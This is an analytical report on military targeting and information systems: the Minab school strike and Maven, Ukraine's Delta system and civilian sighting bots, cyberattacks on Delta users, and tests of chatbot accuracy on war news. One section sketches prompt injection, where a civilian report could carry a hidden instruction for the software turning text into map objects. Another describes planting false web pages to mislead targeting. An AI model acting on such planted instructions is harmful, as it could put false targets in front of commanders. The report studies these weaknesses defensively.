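The news accounts still conflict over the warnings. CNN's sources say that the databases warned of old intelligence and that commanders knowingly went ahead, while Bloomberg's say that some users relied on Maven to give such warnings. The warnings may never have appeared in Maven, or commanders may have seen them while their staff did not. The answer matters for any remedy, because better alerts would help staff who had no warning but would do little about commanders who overrode one. Only the unpublished report is likely to settle this.

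Without needing to settle that question, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It held that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence".

### Would an internet search have prevented the strike?

Albergotti writes that "simply, an internet search could have forestalled the disaster". For that to be true, the information had to be public, a search had to find it, someone had to believe it, and the target list had to be corrected before the missiles were launched.

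The information was public. The school had a website and years of online activity, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. It appeared on Google Maps, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Commercial satellite images showed the playground. The New York Times reports that the building was not always a school and that its opening date is unclear, but by 2026 the evidence of the school was several years old.

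Whether a search would have found the school depends on the search terms. Journalists knew they were looking for a school and knew its name. An analyst who started from the military record might have searched for an IRGC naval facility in Minab and found pages about the base, which would have seemed to confirm the target. To search by the school's name, the analyst would have had to know the school existed, and English-language reports spell its name in at least four ways. Looking up the coordinates on a public map would have worked much better, since it requires no name and shows what else is at the site. But it would also have sent the location of a planned strike to a private company, unless the military kept its own copy of the map.

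A map lookup would probably have found the school, but it would have found many others too. Bases often stand near schools and clinics, and the Minab school was less than 100 yards from the naval installation. To illustrate the workload with invented figures, suppose that analysts look up 1,000 targets at two minutes each, which takes about 33 hours. If a fifth of the targets have a civilian site nearby and each of those needs half an hour with satellite images, that adds 100 hours. Ten analysts could finish in about 13 hours, well within the usual review period, while one person would need more than five days without sleep. This example suggests that the check was feasible for a team of the size Central Command used to have, but impossible for the team that remained.

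The people responsible for the strike might not have believed a web page showing a school at the site. The 2019 analyst's remarks about the change made no difference, but as far as is known they never reached those people, so they are weak evidence that a warning would have been rejected. The warnings that commanders bypassed are better evidence of unwillingness to listen. Even so, a photograph of a painted playground at the target's coordinates is harder to dismiss than a notice that a record is old, when hundreds of records are old. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. The web page would not have had to prove this on its own, only to prompt someone to look at a recent satellite image.

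Getting the correction to the target list in time was the hardest part. The United States and Israel had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites before the war, and the school had been visible for years, so there was plenty of time to find it. But an analyst who found it would still have needed the agency responsible for the entry to change the entry, or a commander to withdraw the target. A note typed into the wrong system, as happened in 2019, would have achieved nothing. In the last day or two before the war, probably only a direct call to the commander's staff would have been fast enough.

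Suppose, as a rough estimate, that the information has a 95% chance of being public, that a search then has an 80% chance of finding it, and that the chances of it being believed and of it being delivered in time are 50% each. The chance that the search prevents the strike is then 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 19%. Making the information certain to be public and the search perfect raises this only to 25%, while leaving those two unchanged and raising belief and delivery to 90% each raises it to 62%. More optimism about commanders would raise the starting figure, but on any similar estimates, improving what happens after the search brings the larger gain.

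Albergotti is right that a search could have prevented the strike, but it is less clear that it would have, because the organisation had lost one correct observation and overridden several warnings.

### Could an enemy fake a school?

One objection to relying on open sources is that an enemy will exploit them. If a website and a map label can take a building off a target list, Iran could give every missile depot both. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a related claim on 10 March, when he alleged that Iranian forces "fire missiles from schools and hospitals". When the Washington Post asked about the claim, his office referred the paper back to his remarks. Hegseth was describing the military use of real schools, which an internet search could not rule out either.

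The objection is correct about web pages alone, since almost anyone can make a school website in an afternoon. The physical evidence in Minab would have been much harder to fake. It included a dividing wall, new entrances, a sports field and, presumably, children arriving every morning. Commercial companies had also photographed the playground by 2018, and Iran could not have altered their archives in 2026. A government could still prepare decoys years ahead, but it would have to build and run something very much like a school at each site.

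A sensible rule would let open sources delay a strike on a fixed building but not cancel it. If a map labeled the target a school, analysts would check recent images and decide based on those. An enemy could then waste analysts' time by planting false labels, which is a real problem at the scale of the Iran campaign. Thousands of fake schools might hide the few warnings that mattered. However, the military usually loses little by waiting a day to strike a building that has stood in one place for decades. The argument for delay is much weaker for a mobile launcher that is about to fire.

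False information can also make a civilian building look like a military target. Someone who wanted the United States to bomb the building, or merely to embarrass itself, could post claims that it housed an IRGC command centre. Open sources should carry less weight as a reason to strike than as a reason to hold off, because a false claim that a school is a depot can lead to the deaths of children, whereas the opposite error may leave a depot standing for a while.

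### What changed in Maven afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. The military has added more open-source intelligence to targeting and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

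These changes address the failure in Minab fairly directly. A system that compares a record marked "IRGC facility" with a map marked "elementary school" can detect a contradiction that the old database entry alone could not have revealed. It isn't public whether the open-source material comes from live web searches or from collections vetted by analysts, so it is unclear how exposed Maven now is to planted pages.

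Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst removes a school from a target list because of a flag, the false entry stays in the database until the responsible agency changes it, and it could reappear in the next plan or in another program that uses the same records. Pentagon officials also stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. That keeps the decision with people, but a commander in a hurry can bypass the new flags, as others bypassed the old warnings.

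Nobody has published how often the flags miss real errors or raise false alarms, so "some anomalies" could mean most of them or very few. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that Palantir had made civilian protection part of its sales message by November. But Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) found no evidence that the early use of Maven in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

The upgrade may also strengthen the assumption that misled some users before the strike, which was that Maven would point out a stale record. They now have a good reason to assume this, which they lacked then, so an unflagged target will look safer than it did before, even when neither the database nor open sources contain anything recent about the building.

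## Ukraine's Delta: a battle-management system reached over the internet

Delta is the Ukrainian armed forces' shared battlefield map, with added software for planning missions, watching drone video and exchanging messages. Ukrainian soldiers can open it in a web browser or on a phone, whereas Maven seems to have been closed to the public internet. Delta uses the internet mainly to connect users to a private system and, unlike Gemini on GenAI.mil, doesn't search the web. Most of its information comes from drones, satellites, cameras and scouts, but some comes from civilians, and Russia has tried to pass off false reports as civilian ones.

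CSIS's late-2024 analysis *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* traces Delta to 2016, when volunteer engineers built a digital map for troops in the Donbas. The defence ministry took it over in 2023. In August 2025 Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, ordered its use at every level of the armed forces and said it would become "the only source for all data exchange", according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU*.

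### Which parts are AI

Most of Delta is ordinary software. In late 2024 soldiers were adding more than 600,000 enemy objects to its map each month. Each object comes with a classification, an image and details of its source, so a user who doubts a report can contact the person who made it. A scheduling tool that looks like a spreadsheet handled about 106,000 drone missions a month. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (January 2026) describes a similar ground-robot tool that generates a report after each mission and calculates a score from set parameters.

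The main AI component is Avengers, which uses computer vision to find military vehicles in video from drones and fixed cameras. The ministry reported in 2024 that Avengers detected about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. In 2025 the ministry said that Avengers could identify about 70% of the equipment in video streams and took 2.2 seconds per object, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*. If both figures applied at the same time and every detection was real, Avengers missed about 5,000 pieces a week. Neither figure measures false alarms, which matter more to a crew about to fire. CSIS writes that Avengers can tell decoys from real targets but gives no success rate.

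Delta also has an AI assistant, probably a language model. It explains how to use the software, such as how to draw a route on the map, but doesn't advise on whether the route is safe. *AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, states that the assistant draws only on designated sources inside the system. The assistant answers about a quarter of the questions that users submit through Delta's web help window.

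Ukraine is developing more ambitious tools. *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026) quotes the official as saying that the advantage will go to the side whose system understands its data better and "proposes solutions". In July 2026 a Ukrainian military research institute presented Marichka, a closed system that works somewhat like ChatGPT. *В Україні створили ШІ для потреб армії* (ForUA, 2026) reports that brigade and regiment commanders currently spend six to twelve hours preparing a decision from about 20 documents. The institute expects Marichka to do this work in minutes, though the commander would still make the decision.

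### How a civilian's report becomes a target

Ukraine's digital ministry launched eVorog ("eEnemy"), a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram, in March 2022 so that civilians could report Russian troops and equipment. It had received more than 450,000 reports by that December and about 660,000 by March 2025. That month, TVP World quoted the minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that hundreds still arrived every week. Even 900 reports a week would be less than 1% of the objects that soldiers were adding to Delta.

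A report starts with an identity check through Diia, the government's app for digital services. In Ukrinform's *Ukrainians actively helping Army via enemy spotting chatbot*, Fedorov argues that this check guarantees good information because the senders must be real Ukrainians and not Russian hoaxers. The check does make it hard for a Russian unit to invent thousands of witnesses, but it only establishes whose account sent a report. Hackers can steal accounts, and a real citizen can be mistaken, sympathetic to Russia or under threat from a soldier. Fedorov adds that the reports are depersonalised, which protects people living under occupation. But if analysts receive no identifier at all, they can't ask a witness a follow-up question or notice that the same person has been wrong before.

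A fake copy of the chatbot could endanger witnesses by collecting the names of those who inform on an occupying army. The digital ministry therefore tells users to open eVorog only from Diia or through its official link, according to UNN.

The chatbot then asks what the person saw, where and when, and uses the phone's satellite navigation to confirm the location, according to The Economist. Fixed questions make reports easier to compare, but they don't stop someone from mistaking a lorry for a rocket launcher. The location check makes it harder for someone in another city to invent a sighting. It is weaker evidence of where the vehicles are, because a witness may be looking across a river, and software can fake a phone's position.

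Analysts next match the report with other sources. The best public description of this step is of Griselda, a separate Ukrainian system that also began as a Telegram bot for civilians and now passes its results to Delta and other military software. Its co-founder Dmytro Shamrai told Lebedeva (2024), in *Turns chaotic data into goals for the Armed Forces*, that in the first months of the invasion the Russians often tried to direct Ukrainian fire at civilian sites. If a report places a Russian barracks in a village cultural centre, Griselda gathers other information about the place, such as whether Russians were there last week and what stands nearby. It draws on satellites, aerial reconnaissance, open sources and hacked enemy databases, and AI does part of the processing. A human operator then decides whether the evidence is good enough.

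Operators often decide in a few seconds, and Shamrai says a new operator needs only a few hours of training. In 2023, Griselda supplied the military with about 4,000 targets a week, with two operators on each shift. That is about one target every two and a half minutes around the clock, not counting rejected reports. At this pace an operator can catch an obvious contradiction but will probably accept a well-prepared false report that matches what is already on file.

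Matching works only if the sources are independent. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 civilian reports are false, and a drone flight confirms 90% of the true ones and, because of decoys, 5% of the false ones. The military then receives 810 true reports and 5 false ones. Now suppose the operator looks for a second civilian report instead of using a drone, and half of the false reports have one because neighbours repeated the same rumour. If 810 true reports still pass, 50 false ones now pass with them, ten times as many as with the drone.

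Finally, the military decides what to do. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, runs its own Telegram bot and says it checks reports with drones and satellite data before sending them to artillery units. The SSU says more than 100,000 messages have helped destroy hundreds of vehicles, but it doesn't say how many messages were wrong. Griselda's staff don't learn what the military decides. This keeps operational secrets from a largely volunteer team, but it also means an operator who approves a false report may never find out.

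Accurate reports can also create a false picture. President Zelensky has said that Delta marks where Russian forces have entered but doesn't show whether they are small sabotage groups or how many soldiers they lost. Euromaidan Press' *Moscow blinds “eyes” of Ukraine’s partners with phantom advances* reports his argument that Russia exploits this to persuade Ukraine's allies that it has occupied ground that is still contested. Zelensky has an obvious interest in explaining apparent losses this way, but the weakness is plausible, and Russia could exploit it by sending a few soldiers into a village, without hacking Delta.

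### Attacks on Delta's users

Most known attacks on Delta target its users. In December 2022, an attacker used a defence ministry employee's hacked mailbox to tell them to update their Delta security certificates. Security Affairs reports that the messages included a PDF imitating a police intelligence digest. Links led to a fake Delta site that installed two programs. According to SC Media, one copied files and the other stole passwords stored in the browser.

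Dan Black writes in RUSI's *Russia's Cyber Campaign Shifts to Ukraine's Frontlines* that, starting in 2023, Russian intelligence shifted its focus from civilian infrastructure to soldiers' phones and computers. Attackers tricked soldiers into giving up their Delta passwords, which would let Russia see the same map as Ukrainian commanders. If a stolen account can add objects to the map, an intruder might also add false ones, though the documented attacks are about spying.

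Attackers can also gain access through captured phones. Russian military hackers gave ground troops instructions and servers for extracting Signal and Telegram messages from phones taken on the battlefield. A Ukrainian expert quoted by RUSI said that after one soldier was captured, Russians could read his unit's group chat for another month. Black traces a deadly strike on a Ukrainian brigade in November 2023 to one soldier's hacked Signal account.

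The attacks have continued. Cloudflare (2026), an internet security company, describes a Russian group that targeted users of Delta and Diia in 2025. One of its tools uses the browser's location function to get the victim's exact coordinates, so a soldier who opens a malicious page may expose a position to shelling. The Record covered a campaign from October to December 2025 in which attackers sent malicious files over Signal and WhatsApp. In July 2026 Ukraine's cyber-response team warned of fake human-verification windows and fake apps, though ThaiCERT's *UAC-0145 Hackers Use ClickFix Technique and Fake Applications* (2026) doesn't link that campaign to Delta in particular.

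### Logins, roles and captured phones

Delta is designed to limit the damage when some of these attacks succeed. Access depends on rank and role, so a stolen account from an infantry platoon should reveal much less than one from a headquarters. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Lessons from cyber warfare* credits this kind of separation and well-tested encryption with preventing serious damage. Restricting access is especially important because Delta never deletes data, so an intruder with wide access could study years of Ukrainian operations.

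Two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password, helps protect accounts, but attackers can still get past it. Recorded Future's *GRU’s BlueDelta Targets Key Networks in Europe with Multi-Phase Espionage Campaigns* (2024) describes how Russian military hackers did so with scripts on hacked routers, in a campaign against webmail users that also targeted Ukraine's defence ministry.

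Many soldiers use their own or donated phones. The ministry offers them software that keeps military apps in an encrypted compartment and lets administrators erase the compartment remotely if the phone is lost. Using the software was voluntary in late 2024. Remote erasure requires somebody to report the loss and the phone to reconnect, so a captor can prevent it by keeping the phone offline. Closing the account on the server works even if the phone is offline, but leaves the data stored on the phone. Delta's mobile app works offline, which is useful when the network fails but presumably means that a captured phone holds some of the map.

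In 2026 an unnamed international company finished a two-month audit of Delta and found no deviations from more than 160 security requirements, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Independent assessment confirms DELTA remains compliant with all cybersecurity standards after scaling*. The audit is good evidence about the software's design, but it is weak evidence about how a tired soldier would respond to a convincing fake message, and it does not show whether the objects on the map are real.

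### Foreign servers and Starlink

Ukraine keeps Delta's data on servers in other countries, so the map survives if a Russian missile destroys a headquarters. The internet connection also makes sharing fast and lets a sighting by one unit appear on the screens of others far away. Griselda can deliver a piece of information 28 seconds after it enters the system, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine develops intelligence system based on artificial intelligence*. Most claims about Delta's value come from the ministry that runs it. Black reports that Moscow has tried to build exact replicas of Delta and a similar Ukrainian system, Kropyva, which is probably better evidence of their value.

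At the front, the connection depends heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service of the US company SpaceX. On the night of 24 July 2025, Starlink failed along the whole front for about two and a half hours. Polskie Radio reports that crews flew missions without video and that one drone commander told reporters his unit had postponed several. Starlink failed again in September, and The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations* reports that service began to return after 34 minutes.

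Those two failures add up to about three hours, or 0.14% of the time from July to September. Few wartime networks would do better, but the percentage understates the problem because every unit lost its link at once, so none could relay for its neighbours. Also, after two hours offline, a map probably still shows trenches in the right place, but the vehicles on it have probably moved.

A provider or its government could also end the service on purpose. In March 2025, during a dispute between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, Ukrainians worried that the United States would cut off Starlink. US officials said it would not, but Ukraine began looking for alternatives, according to Babel's *Starlink outage worldwide lasted for over 2 hours*. Ukraine can prepare for the loss of a cloud host by keeping copies of its data in another country. Replacing thousands of terminals at the front would take much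 longer, so relying on Starlink looks more dangerous than relying on a cloud host.

Connecting Delta to the internet still seems the right choice for Ukraine, because servers within range of Russian missiles could be down for much longer than three hours. The case for connection is weaker for an armed force whose headquarters are safe, or whose enemy can jam or shoot down satellites.

### What carries over to a model that reads the web

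Delta's access controls apply almost unchanged to a language model. If a planning assistant can retrieve only the information its user's role allows, a stolen login or a hostile instruction can expose only that information.

Delta's methods for judging information are harder to transfer to a model that reads the open web. eVorog reports come from identified accounts, but anyone can publish a web page. A model could still check a claim against independent sources, but it would have to work out which pages copied one another. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text they read gives them new instructions. Avengers can mistake a decoy for a tank, but words painted on the decoy can't change its instructions.

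| System | AI? | Where its information comes from | How an outsider could mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta's map | No | Soldiers, sensors and linked systems | Steal a login or stage troop movements |
| Avengers | Yes, computer vision | Drone and camera video | Use decoys or camouflage |
| Delta's assistant | Yes, probably a language model | Designated internal sources | Alter one of those sources |
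| Griselda | Partly, with a human operator | Civilians, social networks, media, satellites and drones | Send false reports or publish false posts |
| ODCR Assistant | Yes | Russian-affiliated media and social platforms | Post something false there |

The ODCR Assistant is the closest of these to a model that reads the web. *Ukraine Develops AI to Track Russian Troops Through Social Media* (Khomenko) reports that a Ukrainian defence innovation centre was testing it in July 2025 to collect and filter posts automatically. Russians write many of those posts, and once they know the system exists, they will have good reason to write posts that mislead it.

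Delta itself may move in that direction. Its developers told CSIS in 2024 that they wanted AI to extract meaning from text and turn it into objects on the map. If they apply this to civilian reports, someone could use a phone to send a sentence that both describes a tank and contains an instruction for the software reading it. The Diia check would show whose account sent it, which would help investigators afterwards but wouldn't keep the object off the map.

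## How accurately chatbots with web access report on wars

The Pentagon has not published an error rate for the chatbots on GenAI.mil, so the best evidence about them comes from tests of commercial chatbots on civilian news. Results range from about 95% of answers right to more than a third wrong, and much of the difference comes from what the testers asked. Chatbots do well on clear questions about events that many outlets cover, and noticeably worse when false claims about the subject are circulating. Some of their strangest mistakes involve photographs and videos of fighting.

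### Ordinary questions about the news

The most favourable results come from Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Over fourteen days in February 2026, they put 2,100 multiple-choice questions to six chatbots with web search. Each question had five possible answers and was based on a BBC article published that day in one of six languages. One question was how many detainees linked to Islamic State had been moved from Syria to Iraq. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%.

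Turning off web search lowered the chatbots' accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%. This supports the Pentagon's claim that search makes Gemini more reliable, at least for recent events.

An officer asking about a bridge wouldn't give the chatbot five answers to choose from, though. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions in April, accuracy fell by 11 to 13 points for the best systems and by 16 to 17 on average. On that basis, a leading chatbot would answer roughly five in six questions correctly.

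Accuracy fell much further when a question contained a mistake. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that four models that had scored between 88% and 96% scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on questions in which the researchers had altered one fact. Officers could easily ask such questions by accident. For example, "Which lane of the bridge at town X is open?" contains a mistake if the bridge has been destroyed. Models that noticed the mistake did not always answer correctly. In the same study, Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly.

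Journalists who graded full written answers were harsher. For the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), staff at 22 public broadcasters judged 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of answers and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. Excluding sourcing problems, 46% of answers to "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers to a question about how many countries would host the football World Cup.

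The two studies' headline figures conflict less than they appear to. A long answer can contain many more errors than a choice among five options, and the journalists also penalized missing context and claims that the cited page didn't support. Gemini did especially badly on sourcing, with significant problems in 72% of its answers, but the broadcasters tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is older than the versions in the February test.

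Chatbots show signs of improvement. Among answers that the BBC graded, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, and the share with an accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. But *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the testing company Forum AI still found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok gave to questions about elections.

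### Questions about false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks chatbots about news claims it has already found to be false. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares ten chatbots in August 2025 with results from a year earlier. The share of answers that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard attributes these changes to the chatbots gaining web search, after which they stopped saying that an event was too recent for them and began to rely on whatever they found.

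The headline doesn't mention that correct answers also became more common. NewsGuard separately reports that the combined rate of false answers and refusals fell from 49% to 35%, which means chatbots debunked 51% of the claims in 2024 and 65% in 2025. On these figures, the 2024 chatbots were better if a false answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a refusal. For a convoy it surely does, because after a refusal the officer has to make a phone call, while a false answer could send trucks to a bridge that isn't there.

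NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January 2026, and they repeated the claims a little over 28% of the time, down from 35% earlier. The drop is weak evidence of progress because, with only ten claims, one claim that every chatbot repeats adds ten points to the average. NewsGuard ran the test again in May but did not put the rate on its public page. The company also supplies data for correcting AI models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they make errors.

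*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the US broadcaster NPR, describes the most recent test, which is also one of the more encouraging. In July, NPR and NewsGuard asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise.

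NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which few other tests have done. The chatbots left a false story completely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries that search engines show above their results did worse than either. An officer who would otherwise use a search engine would therefore probably do better with a chatbot, at least on subjects where reliable pages exist.

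### Pictures from the battlefield

During the Israel-Iran war of June 2025, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to check what they were seeing. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published between 12 and 15 June and used GPT-4.1 to pick out nearly 130,000 about the conflict. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reports that almost half of those posts concerned misinformation and verification.

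DFRLab graded only some of the 130,000. Its best-known figure, an error rate of 31%, comes from Grok's answers about one AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which had over 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under the video 353 times, and it replied 312 times. Before X displayed a correction, 31% of its replies wrongly identified the video as real damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. It also misidentified the text in the picture as "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only words were "Tel Aviv", in Arabic.

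The 2026 Iran war brought far more fakes. Five days into it, a BBC specialist quoted in the EBU's *AI on the frontlines* thought it might already have broken the record for the number of viral AI-generated images and videos in a war. But one of Grok's worst errors was about real footage. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, by the Persian-language fact-checking service Factnameh, reports that when users asked about videos from the Minab school, Grok said they showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. Grok also said a photograph of the victims' graves was from Jakarta. An analyst who trusted those answers would have rejected good evidence that the target was a school. Factnameh picked out striking cases, so its review doesn't show how often Grok was wrong.

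Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested chatbots more systematically. From February 2026, just before publishing each fact-check, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about the claim. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, many of them about the war. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro said genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated.

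OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested the models through a developer connection rather than the products most people use. OpenAI added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the study had used out-of-date Gemini models, and that Gemini's website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. The objection about the developer connection is fair. Google's retest is weaker evidence, because Gemini could by then find Full Fact's articles online.

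| Test | Date | Chatbots | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFRLab | June 2025 | Grok | Judge one AI-generated video | 31% of replies called it real before a correction appeared |
| EBU and BBC | May–June 2025 | Four, free versions | Answer news questions in full | 20% had a significant accuracy problem |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | Ten | Respond to known false claims | 35% repeated them |
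| NewsGuard | January 2026 | Eleven | Respond to ten false claims | Over 28% repeated them |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | Six | Choose among five answers on same-day news | 69–96% right |
| NPR | July 2026 | Six | Respond to 15 state-backed falsehoods | About three-quarters debunked |

AI companies have released newer models since July. They may well do better, but no result here covers them.

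### Chatbots lean on human fact-checkers

Grok's answers about the airport video improved abruptly at 2:40 p.m. on the day DFRLab examined, about a minute after X began showing a community note (a correction written by users) under the post. Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though it still sometimes called the footage real.

Something similar happened when the Iran war began in 2026. Grok mentioned Factnameh three times the day before the war, 147 times on the first day and 214 times on the second, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). By the ceasefire on 8 April, it had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages, often in connection with Minab. ASL19 works with Factnameh, and its count doesn't show whether Grok's answers were correct. The pattern is probably real, though, because Full Fact also saw several models correct themselves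 after it published its articles.

Human checks take time, and most posts never get one. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts on X, on all subjects, that users had asked Grok about. Grok's median reply time was 59 seconds. Of the posts, 84.4% had no community note of any kind, and where X did display one, it appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. A planner who asks about a bridge an hour after an explosion is therefore asking when the chatbot has the fewest human checks to draw on. Fact-checkers also choose claims that many people have seen, and few people outside the area will ever argue about that bridge.

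### Why the answers go wrong

Most of the errors in the Stanford test began with the search. Of 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% came from failing to find a relevant page and 32.7% from using a page about the same subject that gave different facts. In one case, a BBC Hindi article said Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. The model found an English-language industry site that said 10–12%, and answered 10%. Search engines favour pages that match the query and that other people link to or read, and a false page can meet both criteria.

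Language affects which pages the chatbots find. Accuracy averaged 79% in Hindi, against 89–91% in the other five languages, and the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Russian and Arabic did not show this gap, which is reassuring for some military uses. But a district newspaper in a war zone may be harder to find than the BBC, which is easy to find in all six languages.

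Even the right page may be out of date, because early reports of violence are often wrong, as the first death tolls from Minab were. The EBU and BBC found significant faults in 47% of answers about how many people an earthquake in Myanmar had killed, even though the story had stopped changing by then. Finland's public broadcaster noticed that assistants combined articles from different dates into one account. One Copilot answer to a Dutch broadcaster described Francis as the current pope and also reported that he had died in April. A chatbot could similarly describe a bridge as both open and destroyed if it found one page from before an attack and one from after.

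Chatbots have even more trouble with images. Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media-literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what a picture shows partly from the wording of the question. Grok identified an AI-generated video of falling missiles as real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel when users asked in English, but linked it to Gaza when they asked in Arabic. Mahadevan recommends narrow questions, such as what text is visible or what is too blurred to identify, and advises against asking "Is this real?"

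Better search might not make chatbots more accurate about wars, and can even make them less accurate. DFRLab describes a fake video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, which Grok judged authentic because CBS News, CNN and Newsweek had accurately reported strikes on the city. Those reports showed that such a scene was plausible, and Grok treated that as evidence that the video was genuine.

Chatbots also omit their sources' doubts or mention them where readers may overlook them. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer mentioned that Meta AI could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end. A hurried reader could easily miss that caveat, and a second program shortening the answer for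 a commander's briefing could easily omit it.

Finally, chatbots rarely admit uncertainty. In the EBU and BBC study, they refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. The report cites OpenAI researchers who blame training and testing methods that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Models can decline to confirm a claim, however. In June 2025, a joke post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. DFRLab checked more than 170 of Grok's replies, and all of them said Grok could not verify the claim.

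### Five reports or one copied five times

A false claim can look well supported when many reports repeat it, even if they all rely on the same source. During the June 2025 war, a false story spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it six days later, and six repeated it as fact. The AI company Perplexity's automated account on X also confirmed the story, citing "multiple credible reports".

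Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters. Say an officer thinks there is a 20% chance that a bridge has been destroyed, which is odds of 1 to 4. Reports of its destruction are three times as likely to appear if it really is destroyed as if it is standing. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by three:

- One report gives odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%.
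- Two give 9 to 4, or about 69%.
- Five give 243 to 4, or about 98%.

If four of the five pages copied the first, they add no evidence, so the probability stays at 43%. A chatbot would show five links in either case, but the officer should choose another road at 98%, while sending a drone makes more sense at 43%.

Reports can overlap even when neither copies the other. Two witnesses who saw smoke from the same side of the river may make the same mistake, so their accounts together count for more than one report but less than two independent ones. If the five pages trace back to somebody who wanted the convoy to turn around, even the first report may deserve less than threefold weight.

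Chatbots can sometimes trace a claim to its origin. When NPR asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, it warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and related accounts. An officer can likewise ask a chatbot which pages have their own witness, photograph or official source, and which repeat another page. None of the audits measures how accurately chatbots answer that question, although such a measurement would be more useful to a planner than another count of correct headlines.

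### The Marines' trial in the Pacific

The 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, a US crisis-response force, used generative AI to monitor foreign media during a deployment to the Pacific that lasted much of 2024. In DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific*, Captain Kristin Enzenauer describes a tool from the company Vannevar Labs that filtered and summarised mentions of the unit. Officers presented the results to commanders "probably biweekly". Major Victor Castro says the unit also used a generative model to summarise situation reports, and had tools on both unclassified and classified systems.

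In these tasks, a mistake about how a newspaper had portrayed the unit would rarely put anyone in danger, and the slow schedule left time to read the original articles. The officers did not make clear whether the Vannevar tool searched the live web or a collection the company had already gathered.

The officers did not tell DefenseScoop how anyone checked the summaries, how often they were wrong, or how many relevant articles the tool missed. Missed articles are harder to notice than wrong statements because the summary doesn't show what was left out. Copying could also distort the results, because if twenty websites republished one hostile article about the Marines, a count of mentions would suggest widespread criticism. A linguist could have done a basic check by reading a random sample of the raw articles before seeing the AI's summary, and then comparing the two.

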